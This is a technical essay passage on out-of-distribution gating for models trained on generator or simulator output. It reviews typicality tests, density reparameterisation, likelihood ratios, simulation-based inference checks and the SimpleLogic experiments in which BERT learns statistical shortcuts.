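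The other correction is to refuse inputs with unusually high probability as well as those with unusually low probability. It relies on the typical set, the inputs whose surprisal is close to the generator's average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain the idea with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but when d is large nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √d from the centre, so a sample at the centre would be very unusual despite its high density.

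A sequence of N independent draws is typical if its surprisal divided by N lies within some small ε of the entropy, which is the average surprisal of one draw. For large N, the set of typical sequences contains almost all the probability. A single input counts as a long sequence only if it has many roughly independent parts, as an image with thousands of pixels may.

Toy expressions are much too short for a typicality test. Their average surprisal is 16.8 bits, exactly that of a three-digit expression, so the test would rate three-digit expressions as normal although they are only 6.9 percent of the output. The input 7 is 12.8 bits below the average and a five-digit expression is 12.8 bits above it, so the test would rate them as equally normal, although 7 belongs to the generator's most common kind of output and five-digit expressions make up less than 3 percent.

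Experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues also suggest that the test works better on groups of inputs than on single ones. They trained image models on photographs of clothing, then checked whether the test could pick out handwritten digits, which such models often rate as more probable than clothing. With one type of model, the test flagged 14 percent of pairs of digits and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 2 percent of clothing batches. With another type, it flagged about 1 percent of batches of letters even with 25 images per batch, because the letters' scores overlapped almost perfectly with those of the clothing. A gate has to check requests one at a time, so batches would be more useful for checking whether a whole day's requests resemble the generator's output.

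Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) add in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75 percent heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore no reason to prefer it over other sets that share those properties.

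### Why a perfect density isn't enough

When a generator's output is continuous, such as a position or a temperature, each exact value has probability zero, so the score has to be a probability density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that densities have a further weakness even when they are known exactly.

A simulator that throws darts uniformly at a disc of radius 1 might record each dart's distance r from the centre. The density of r is 2r, so hits near the centre get the lowest scores. If the simulator records r² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and all hits score the same. If it records r⁴, hits near the centre get the highest scores. The scores change even though the darts are the same and each number can be converted exactly into the others.

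In general, re-encoding divides the density at each point by the factor by which the new encoding stretches the space there. Le Lan and Dinh prove two consequences, for densities that are positive everywhere on a convex space:

1. For any continuous scoring function that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible re-encoding under which the density of every point equals its score.
2. In two or more dimensions, for any two interior points, there is an invertible re-encoding that leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but exchanges the densities of the two points.

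The first result means that an unlucky choice of coordinates can produce any ranking. The second means that a normal point and an anomaly can swap ranks even if we require a familiar distribution, such as a Gaussian. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they use only the density.

The argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, the verdict on an input shouldn't depend on how the input is encoded. A designer could reject this principle and defend one encoding as the right one for measuring rarity, but designers usually choose units and coordinates for other reasons.

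Most of this doesn't apply to a grammar, because its outputs are discrete and have actual probabilities, which a one-to-one re-encoding doesn't change. If the toy generator produced `+34` in place of `(3+4)`, the probability would still be 0.00072. The ranking of expressions by probability would also stay the same under any such re-encoding.

Two related problems remain. First, the score depends on what counts as one input, which Le Lan and Dinh also point out for tokenisation and other ways of dividing up text. The expressions (3+4) and (3+3) each have probability 0.00072, but if the designer treats (3+4) and (4+3) as the same problem, their combined probability is 0.00144, twice that of (3+3). Second, dividing by length makes the score depend on the encoding again. With digits written as numerals, 7 has more bits per character than (3+4). With digits written as English words, `seven` has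 0.81 bits per character and `(three+four)` has 0.87, so the order is reversed.

A one-to-one re-encoding, continuous or discrete, doesn't change whether an input is in the generator's support, because an impossible output stays impossible however it is written. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere, partly because a little random noise would make it so, but a grammar has no such noise unless its designer adds some.

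### The best test needs a distribution nobody has

All these scores depend only on the generator. If the distribution of out-of-scope requests is also known, a test can compare the two. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the generator and q(x) its probability among out-of-scope requests. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more out-of-scope requests than one based on the ratio p(x)/q(x), for any given rate of wrongly refusing the generator's output.

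For the school's homework page, we can model unwanted requests as the output of a program like the toy generator, except that it only multiplies, with probability 0.4. The probabilities of the digits cancel in the ratio, and so does most of the effect of length. The ratio for ((9*9)*(9*9)) is (0.2/0.4)³, or one eighth. For (((3+4)*2)+5) it is infinite, because the multiplying program never produces a plus sign. The two expressions tied on the raw score, but the ratio separates them. This ratio would be the wrong test if the unwanted requests were mostly long sums.

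The ratio also withstands the re-encoding argument, because stretching the space changes p and q by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh note that an ordinary density threshold is itself a ratio test, with a uniform distribution as q. A deployer who uses one therefore assumes that out-of-scope inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, but no such distribution exists for strings of unlimited length.

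In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid needing real out-of-scope data. They trained one model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and a second, the background model, on the same DNA with random mutations. They then scored each input by the ratio of its likelihood under the first model to its likelihood under the second. The first model's likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, much as the toy score depends on length. Used alone, that likelihood separated the known bacteria from newly discovered ones with an AUROC of 0.626 (the chance that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is guessing). The ratio raised this to 0.755. For telling clothing from handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091, far worse than guessing, to 0.996.

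These are large gains, but the background model is still a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and Ren and colleagues chose the amount of mutation using other unfamiliar bacteria. No background works for every kind of input, because Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score computed from a single input, there are other distributions that the score separates from the generator no better than chance. In the toy language, if a user sent only multiplications of nines, with the same mixture of lengths as the generator, their inputs would have exactly the same distribution of likelihood scores as the generator's output.

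In their experiment with celebrity photographs, knowing the generator exactly did not improve detection. They took a trained image model as the true source of the data, so that its densities were correct by definition, and trained a second, worse model on 40,000 of its samples. The exact densities detected the photographs with an AUROC of 0.96, and the second model's densities detected them with an AUROC of 0.98. The second model did better because its errors happened to lower the photographs' scores more than those of the genuine samples.

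This can only happen when the two distributions overlap. If the generator could never produce any of the out-of-scope inputs, each has probability zero, and an exact check separates them perfectly with no knowledge of q. Requests in English are an example for the toy specialist. Zhang and colleagues prove that every test must make some errors if the supports overlap, as they do for ((9*9)*(9*9)).

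Exactness matters a great deal in the case without overlap. Suppose a generator produces a million different inputs equally often, and a learned model of it wrongly spreads 1 percent of its probability evenly over 10,000 impossible ones. The model then gives each impossible input a slightly higher probability than any possible one, although 99 percent of its samples are correct. Zhang and colleagues think errors like this explain why image models give the wrong pictures such high probabilities. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, favour an explanation based on typical sets, and the question is open. A gate that runs the generator's own grammar doesn't make this kind of error.

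### Easy to sample, hard to score

Having the generator doesn't always make the score practical to compute. Some of the simple circuits that Kearns and colleagues studied allow a quick membership check but almost certainly have no fast evaluator, their term for a program that takes an output and returns its probability.

Their proof can be illustrated with a party. The generator tosses a coin for each person to decide whether they come, then outputs two bits for every pair of people. The first bit is 1 if at least one of the two comes, or if a further coin toss forces it to 1. The second bit shows whether that toss forced the first. Suppose every pair's first bit is 1 and only some of them were forced. Computing the probability of this output requires counting the guest lists that include at least one person from each unforced pair. This counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at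 least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

Kearns and colleagues also study circuits of parity gates, where each output bit is 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. Here evaluation is easy, but all possible outputs turn out to be equally probable, so the score adds nothing to a membership check. (There are also distributions for which a learner can find an evaluator but not a generator, as Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, shows. That is no obstacle for a gate whose makers already have the generator.)

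Running the generator many times and counting how often an input appears cannot replace an evaluator, because a particular input may be too rare to count. For example, one particular eight-digit toy expression would appear about once in 465 trillion runs. The problem is worse for many scientific simulators.

### Dependencies that rule probabilities miss

The inside algorithm gives an input's exact probability when the generator is a probabilistic grammar. Many generators are programs whose choices depend on one another in ways the grammar doesn't capture, so the grammar's probabilities are only approximate for them.

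*ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates inputs for testing software, gives an example from the database language SQL. A query can have a GROUP BY clause, which sorts rows into groups, and a HAVING clause, which filters those groups. HAVING is more common in queries that have GROUP BY, but a grammar with a separate rule for each clause treats the two choices as independent. If 20 percent of queries had GROUP BY, half of those also had HAVING, and no other queries had HAVING, such a grammar would give the combination a probability of 2 percent instead of the true 10 percent. It would also give HAVING without GROUP BY a probability of 8 percent instead of zero. A designer can fix this case with extra rules, but would have to know about each dependency first.

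ExplainFuzz replaces the grammar's fixed probabilities with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can compute exact probabilities in time proportional to its size. It builds the circuit much like a CYK table for all strings up to a maximum length, with a node for each combination of grammar symbol and stretch of the string. Each node has its own probabilities, learned from examples, so the same rule can be common at the start of an input and rare near the end.

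Baiget and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven formats using perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average bits per token, so lower is better. The circuits lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.27 overall. They reduced it from 1.88 to 1.32 for JSON and from 1.52 to 1.34 for SQL, but raised it from 2.13 to 2.19 for the short commands of the Redis database. Small differences per token compound, so for an average SQL query of 30 tokens, the scores differ by a factor of about 40. The test inputs came from the same mutated seed examples as the training inputs, so the circuits might do less well on queries from other sources.

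A model with low perplexity can also make a poor gate. Circuits that ignored the grammar had the lowest perplexity on two of the seven formats. When Baiget and colleagues sampled 100,000 strings from such a circuit in another format, only 12.9 percent were well-formed, so a gate based on its scores would assign fairly high probabilities to many impossible inputs.

The circuits may be most useful to a deployer for computing the probability of a whole kind of input, such as all queries that contain a given word. In a circuit trained on one small set of SQL examples, 21 percent of queries had a JOIN and 1 percent had HAVING. A gate could refuse constructs that appear in fewer than, say, one training input in a thousand. That frequency is a closer measure of how much practice the model had with a construct than the probability of any single query. But these figures come from a model fitted to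 samples, so they are less exact than the generator's own rules. The circuits also can't score inputs longer than their maximum length, which was between 15 and 50 tokens in the perplexity tests.

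## Simulators whose probabilities cannot be computed

Many specialists in science learn from simulators, and for most simulators nobody can compute how probable an output is. These specialists do simulation-based inference, which means working backwards from a measurement to the simulator settings that could have produced it. In the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a simulated ball throw. The simulator takes the angle of the throw, adds a random tailwind and a random measurement error, and returns a distance. Training has three steps:

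1. Draw 1,000 angles from the prior, a distribution of plausible angles between 0 and 90 degrees.
2. Run the simulator once for each angle to get a distance.
3. Train a network to go from a distance to a probability distribution over angles.

The network's output approximates the posterior, which is the probability of each angle given the measured distance. The posterior for 13 metres has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both travel that far. The trained network takes only milliseconds per measurement. Users apply it to real throws, although every throw in its training data was simulated.

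### Why the likelihood is out of reach

The likelihood is the probability density of an output given the simulator's settings. Many combinations of wind and measurement error lead to the same distance, so the likelihood has to add them all up. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, write it as an integral over all the ways the program could have run:

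p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, ξ | θ) dξ

Here x is the output, θ the settings and ξ all the random choices hidden inside the run. A computer can do the integral for the ball, but realistic simulators may have thousands of hidden variables. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) gives the example of an epidemic in which only recoveries are recorded, so the likelihood sums over every course of infections that fits them. A table like the inside algorithm's won't help here, because it would need an entry for every state the simulation could be in partway through, and there are usually far too many.

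A gate has to score an input under all plausible settings θ, not just one, which adds a second integral to the first: p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ. Statisticians call this quantity the evidence. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for simulation-based inference, calls it "doubly intractable".

A membership check wouldn't need probabilities, but measurement noise makes it useless, just as random corruption does for a grammar. Suppose the simulated ball never flies further than 17 metres and the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. A reading of 30 metres would require an error of at least 26 standard deviations. The probability of such an error is about 10⁻¹⁴⁹, which is still above zero, so an exact check would accept the reading, and minus 30 metres too. A gate can instead refuse inputs whose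 probability is negligible under every setting, but that again requires a threshold on a density, and the density depends on the choice of units and coordinates.

A gate can still check some exact rules when the simulator's probabilities cannot be computed. In the epidemic data of Chatha and colleagues, each number is the share of people infected so far, which cannot fall from one day to the next. A gate could reject any falling series, provided that real records also obey the rule. But Chatha and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the simulated numbers so that their density model trains properly, and this noise can make a series fall. The gate should therefore apply such rules before anyone adds noise.

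### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between the data a simulator produces and the data the real process produces. For example, a gust stronger than any in the simulator could carry the ball past every simulated distance, or someone could throw it backwards, at an angle the prior excludes. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network's output can be erratic in such cases, and that it may neither match the answer for the nearest simulated distance nor show high uncertainty.

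The training objective averages the network's error over simulated data, so it does not determine what the network does with a distance that no simulation produced. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a good score on held-out simulations does not show the network handles such distances well, because those simulations come from the same simulator.

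Slower exact methods don't have this problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) evaluates the likelihood at the actual measurement. If it converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the stated model, even if that model fits badly. As data accumulate, this posterior normally settles on the pseudo-true value, the setting whose predictions come closest to the real process. Approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the settings whose simulations resemble the observation, has a comparable guarantee and needs no likelihood. Kelly and colleagues found no such guarantee for neural networks. Kühmichel and colleagues add that, under a simulation gap, the network's answer may not be a valid Bayesian conclusion from any model.

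Schmitt and colleagues measured this drift with a model of how people make quick decisions. The model's likelihood is computable, so MCMC could supply the exact posterior. They replaced 10 percent of the reaction times with contaminated ones and compared the network's posterior with the exact one on 100 datasets per condition. The median distance between the two was 0.25 for clean data, 0.55 when the contaminated responses were very slow, as if from mind wandering, and 2.66 when they were fast guesses. Because the exact posterior also came from a model without contamination, these figures show how far the network was from the correct answer under that model, which may differ from its distance from the truth.

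Exact methods can still mislead, because the best-fitting parameter values of a wrong model may be meaningless. Networks sometimes give sensible answers even when the model is wrong. Kelly and colleagues fitted a simple time-series model to data from a quite different process, for which the sensible answer was zero. A network that estimated the posterior directly gave that answer, while one that estimated the likelihood gave a value at the edge of the allowed range. They say it is hard to predict which will happen. Exact methods are also too slow for some jobs. Schmitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million datasets that would have taken years with MCMC.

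### Four checks on an observation

The simplest check is a prior predictive check, in which the user runs the simulator with settings drawn from the prior and sees whether the real observation falls within the range of the results. If the output is complicated, the user compares summaries, such as the peak and total of an epidemic. The check misses an observation whose peak and total are each ordinary but never occur together in the simulations.

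A more thorough check fits a density model to the simulated data and scores the observation by its density under that model. Chatha and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a network that turns a complicated distribution into a bell curve through reversible steps. They compute the share of simulated datasets that score lower than the observation, and reject the simulator if this share is below a threshold such as 5 percent.

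One experiment applied the test to outbreaks in a population of 100 over ten time steps. A standard epidemic model, in which people catch the disease, recover and stay immune, generated 1,000 "observed" outbreaks. At the 5 percent threshold, the test wrongly rejected this true model 3.6 percent of the time. It rejected a model in which patients never recover 41.9 percent of the time, and one in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are ill 42.0 percent of the time, so it missed both errors in most outbreaks. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 10 percent increased the rejection rate for the latter model only from 41.4 to 42.6 percent. It seems that about four in ten outbreaks were clearly inconsistent with that model and nearly all the rest looked normal under it.

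Density models work poorly on very large inputs, so the third check uses a compressed version of the data. Most inference networks already contain a summary network, which reduces each dataset to a short list of numbers. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve. They measure how far the summaries of real data lie from those of simulated data, using the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares the average similarity within each group to the average similarity between the groups, and is zero when the two distributions match. Computing the discrepancy on fresh simulations shows how large it gets by chance, which gives the threshold.

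In the reaction-time experiment, this score rose in the same order as the network's error, from 0.45 for clean data to 1.18 with slow responses and 2.68 with fast guesses. In a model of tumour tissue with four hand-made summaries, it detected almost every case in which cell death affected 75 percent of cells. A harder experiment used a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. Schmitt and colleagues left out one part of the simulator at a time, generated data from the reduced version, and counted how often the test detected the change, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent.

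| Part left out | One time series | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| How cases get reported | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| The "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

The real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the full model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because there was only one real series, and with one series the test fails to detect a missing carrier stage 37 percent of the time. Chatha and colleagues similarly complain that the score is noisy without many independent datasets. A gate that judges requests one at a time has the same limitation, because it always tests a single dataset.

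The score is also a rough guide to the size of the network's error. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to recover the handwriting style from generated images of the digits 0 to 4, then gave it images of 5 to 9. All five new digits had high scores and large errors, but the 9 had the highest score and the smallest error. When the network also received the digit's label, familiar digits in extreme handwriting scored 0.17 and the 9 scored 2.47, but the familiar digits had the larger error (0.90 against 0.69).

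The strongest check estimates the evidence itself by rearranging Bayes' rule:

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side doesn't contain θ, so every setting must give the same answer. Suppose that for a throw of 13 metres, an angle of 25 degrees has likelihood 0.4, prior density 0.01 and posterior density 0.05. The evidence is then 0.08. If 60 degrees has likelihood 0.2 and prior density 0.02, its posterior density must also be 0.05. If the network returns 0.01 instead, the implied evidence is 0.4, and the mismatch with 0.08 shows that the network has made an error. Deistler and colleagues recommend averaging over many settings drawn from the network's posterior, but this needs a computable likelihood, which is usually unavailable. BayesFlow can substitute a second network that estimates the likelihood. That network learns from the same simulations, so neither network is reliable outside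 their range.

Current advice is to use several of these checks. Deistler and colleagues suggest doing the first two before training the inference network, and changing the prior or the simulator if a check fails. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend using any standard outlier score to test whether real data are typical in the summary space. They also describe training on deliberately corrupted simulations, which loses some accuracy but makes the network much more robust to outliers.

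### A wrong simulator can pass every check

Suppose the tape measure on the real field has stretched, so that a throw of 14.3 metres reads as 13. The simulator often produces 13-metre throws, so every check passes, as would an exact check if one existed, and the network confidently returns the wrong angles. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* that a single observation inside the simulator's support cannot reveal that the simulator is wrong.

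A simulator's training answers are correct only for the simulated world. A gate in front of a specialist trained on them can at best show that an input looks like the simulator's output. The specialist's answers about the real process are reliable only if the simulator also describes that process well enough. The toy arithmetic specialist doesn't have this problem, because its training answers are correct by ordinary arithmetic.

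More observations help somewhat. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, estimate the simulation gap from a collection of real measurements without known answers, since one measurement carries little information about it. A hundred throws that all measured short might reveal the stretched tape. But the same measurements could equally result from people throwing at different angles from those in the prior, so the user still has to assume what kind of error is likely.

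Compression can also hide an observation that lies outside the support. Pierre and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional cloud of simulated points and an observation beside it. Each of the observation's coordinates is within the simulated range, so a summary that keeps only one coordinate makes the observation look normal. Schmitt and colleagues found the same effect in a network that estimated the centre of a two-dimensional bell curve from 100 points. With two summaries, enough to record the centre, the test detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong spread or contaminated noise. With four summaries it detected all three. However, the extra summaries also let the wrong spread and contaminated noise disturb the network's estimates, which they had hardly affected before.

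Pierre and colleagues had 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogues, each described by 3,677 numbers, and one real sky survey. The real survey lay clearly outside the simulations in the three directions along which the simulations varied least. A standard compression, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, would have discarded those three. Another warning sign was that networks with nearly equal errors on simulated data gave very different posteriors for the real survey. Pierre and colleagues recommend comparing networks this way as a test, but warn that agreement between them proves nothing.

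### What the simulator still provides

Premise B therefore fails for most simulators, and a detector trained on the simulator's output replaces the exact check. (Prior-fitted networks are in much the same position.) The maker of such a detector still has an advantage over someone with only a fixed collection of real data, because the simulator can generate as many in-scope examples as the computing budget allows.

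Running the simulator many times helps most with controlling false alarms. To set a threshold that rejects one simulated input in a thousand, the maker can run the simulator a million times and find the score that a thousand of the runs fall below. The true false alarm rate will then almost certainly be between 0.09 and 0.11 percent. With only 1,000 examples, the threshold would depend on just one of them. This rate is for simulated inputs, and even a harmless simulation gap can make it higher for real ones.

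Fresh simulations also improve the networks. Kühmichel and colleagues note that a network cannot overfit if each simulation appears in training only once. Its makers can test it on hundreds of new simulations with known settings and check, for instance, whether its 90 percent ranges contain the true setting 90 percent of the time.

Chatha and colleagues also use simulations to check the detector. They train a classifier to tell the simulator's output from samples of the density model, and trust the density model if the classifier does no better than chance. This test finds large errors but may miss small ones that matter. If the learned model misplaces 1 percent of its probability, as in the earlier example, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5 percent of the time.

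Simulations from the same generator cannot show how many out-of-scope inputs the detector misses. A second simulator can supply some test cases. Pierre and colleagues ran alternative galaxy simulators with the same underlying cosmology, and some of the 3,677 numbers differed by up to 12 standard deviations. But simulations can be scarce, since a single accurate run in fluid dynamics can take several days, according to *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025).

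## Inputs the generator could produce but the model has not learned to handle

Premise C is that the specialist behaves as trained on every input in the generator's support. A membership check can't establish this, because the network may have learned something other than the generator's rules. Ordinary users can enter inputs where the two differ without trying to make the model fail.

### How little of the support a training file contains

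The toy generator can produce about 5.5 × 10¹² different expressions with eight digits, because there are 429 ways to place the brackets, 128 ways to choose the seven operators and 100 million ways to choose the digits. A billion draws contain about 12 million of these expressions, which is at most about two in every million that exist.

A model may have learned to handle inputs it never saw, because training is meant to make it generalise. A network that had learned to work out the innermost brackets first could evaluate all 5.5 trillion expressions after seeing very few of them. The makers can measure how well the network generalises by testing it on fresh output from the generator, in which nearly all the long expressions will be new to it.

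Low coverage alone is therefore weak evidence against premise C. The important question is how well a good score on fresh generator output predicts performance on the inputs that users send.

### What a good average guarantees

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces input x, q(x) the probability that a user sends it, and e(x) the chance that the model gets it wrong. The average error in testing is Σ p(x)e(x), and the average error in use is Σ q(x)e(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

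Σ q(x)e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x)e(x) ≤ max[q(x)/p(x)] · Σ p(x)e(x).

The error in use is at most the error in testing times the largest value of the density ratio q/p. Without a membership gate, users could send inputs with p(x) = 0, and there would be no bound. The table shows the bound for a toy specialist that gets 0.1 percent of the generator's output wrong.

| What users send | Largest q/p | Highest possible error |
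|---|---|---|
| The generator's own mixture | 1 | 0.1% |
| Only three-digit expressions, in the generator's proportions | 14.5 | 1.4% |
| Only eight-digit expressions, in the generator's proportions | 85 | 8.5% |
| Only (3+4) | 1,389 | 100% |
| Only one particular eight-digit expression | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 100% |

No better bound is possible without knowing more about the model, since all its errors could be on the inputs where the ratio is largest.

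For a single input x, the bound is the average error divided by p(x), so it is uninformative when p(x) is below the average error. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, its error on x is either 0 or 1, so a bound below 1 proves that the answer is right. With an average error of 0.1 percent, the bound proves the specialist right only on the ten single digits.

Extending the proof to every eight-digit expression would require an average error below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ random tests with no failures. Testing every eight-digit expression once would take 1/250 as many tests.

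A more even training distribution doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore et al., 2025) gives an example in which every input is equally likely and the rule is very simple. The task is to say whether the first of two numbers is at least as large as the second. A learner might instead pick up the rule that the first must be strictly larger. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ pairs of random 50-bit numbers. Until the training data contains such a pair, no learner can tell which rule produced the answers, though users may well ask about equal numbers.

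The makers of a specialist can fix this case by having the generator produce more equal pairs. György and colleagues show that a well-chosen set of 2d + 2 examples, where d is the number of input bits, is enough to teach one simple type of learner any rule of the right form exactly. They add that for more powerful learners the smallest such set is larger and may be infeasible to compute. The makers also have to know which cases to include.

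### Two samplers for the same logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran what amounts to a direct test of premise C. They used SimpleLogic, a family of logic problems in a fixed English template. A problem might state that Alice is kind and proud, that anyone kind is calm, and that anyone calm and proud is witty, and then ask whether Alice is witty. The rules of the format are:

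- a problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150
- it has at least one fact, and at most four rules per adjective
- each rule has one to three conditions
- the answer takes at most six steps of reasoning (two in the example)

In *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, Van den Broeck (2023) says there are about 10³⁶⁰ possible problems. A short program can solve any of them by forward chaining, which means applying the rules to the known facts, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new follows.

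The network was BERT, a transformer with 12 layers. Zhang and colleagues first proved that it is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. Attention checks whether a rule's conditions have already been proved, and the rest of the layer marks the rule's conclusion as true if they all have. With these weights, the network solved every problem of up to ten steps. Suitable weights therefore exist, so if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, training did not find them.

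They then trained BERT on problems from two different generators. Rule-priority picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. Label-priority first sets which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules consistent with that. Each generator supplied 80,000 problems for each number of reasoning steps. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would have been a poor choice, because over 99.99 percent of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of steps. The last row uses a variant of label-priority that tends to give more alternative proofs of the same conclusion.

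| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
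| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each network did well on new problems from its own generator but badly on problems from the other, sometimes little better than chance. The rule-priority generator could have produced every problem that the rule-priority network got wrong, so a membership gate would have admitted them all.

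The density-ratio bound helps explain the pattern. At six steps, the rule-priority network's error rose from 4.5 to 42.7 percent, so some problems must be at least 9.5 times as common in label-priority data as in rule-priority data. With 10³⁶⁰ possible problems, the largest ratio could be far higher. In an equal mixture of the two kinds of data, every problem is at least half as common as in either kind alone. A network that does well on the mixture therefore has to do well on both, but the bound does not guarantee that it will do well on data from a third generator.

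Zhang and colleagues say that both generators can produce every SimpleLogic problem, but the label-priority procedure, as printed in their appendix, seems to miss some. It sorts the adjectives into layers, with the facts in the first, and gives each adjective in a later layer a rule whose conditions all come from the layer just before. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is kind, anyone kind is calm, and the only rule for being witty requires being both kind and calm. Kind and calm belong in different layers, so the procedure can't produce this problem. Some of the label-priority network's failures may therefore be on inputs that its own generator can't produce. This doesn't explain the rule-priority network's failures, so they are better evidence against premise C.

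### Shortcuts that work for one generator

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical shortcuts, features of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often true in problems with more rules. In rule-priority data, the answer is true for about half the problems with 38 rules and for 93 percent of those with 80. Another shortcut is the average number of conditions per rule, because rules with more conditions apply less often.

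One test of whether BERT used the number of rules was a version of the rule-priority data in which the answer was true half the time for every number of rules up to 80. BERT trained on the original data got 95.5 percent of the original six-step problems right but only 88.3 percent of the balanced ones, so it had been relying on the number of rules. Training on the balanced data raised its score on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3 to 68.1 percent.

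Removing one shortcut required generating ten times as many problems and discarding most of them. Removing several at once requires generating far more. Among rule-priority problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8 percent are true. The share rises to 97.5 percent among those whose average number of conditions also falls within a narrow range, and to 99.1 percent among those that also have exactly 58 rules. Balancing that last group without shrinking it would take almost 56 times as many problems. There are also many features that nobody has thought to measure.

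Testing on fresh output from the same generator won't reveal a shortcut the model has learned, because the shortcut works on that output too. A second generator for the same problems can reveal it. The model's makers should keep the second generator for testing, since the results for the mixture show that adding it to the training data may just move the failures elsewhere.

### Newer models do better when they write out the steps

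It is unclear how closely this BERT matched the definition of a specialist, because accounts of its training differ. BERT normally comes pretrained on ordinary text, and Zhang and colleagues describe this one as pretrained, but György and colleagues say it was trained from scratch. If it was pretrained, premise A was false as well. The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* reports the same kind of failure for T5, another transformer normally pretrained on text.

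Van den Broeck argued in 2023 that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because accuracy on the training distribution was already about 99 percent. Training models to write out their reasoning steps has helped much more. György and colleagues trained a newer type of transformer, which writes one token at a time, on rule-priority problems. When the training data included every step of forward chaining, the model's accuracy was 100 percent on those problems, to the precision reported, and 99.9 percent on label-priority problems. Models that had to give the answer immediately did much worse.

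The result removes most of the failure that Zhang and colleagues found, and a generator can often supply such steps with little extra work. György and colleagues still don't count it as exact learning, because the model gets about one label-priority problem in a thousand wrong. They also warn that ordinary training may be unable to remove the last errors. They cite a case from Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic task perfectly, but made errors after further training on examples of that task.

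Models that write out their steps can still fail on unfamiliar names. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 60 to 75 million parameters from scratch on similar problems with written steps, keeping 100 names out of the training data. The models did well with names they had seen, but an ordinary transformer failed even when only the name in the question was new. It either ignored the name or replaced it with a familiar one.

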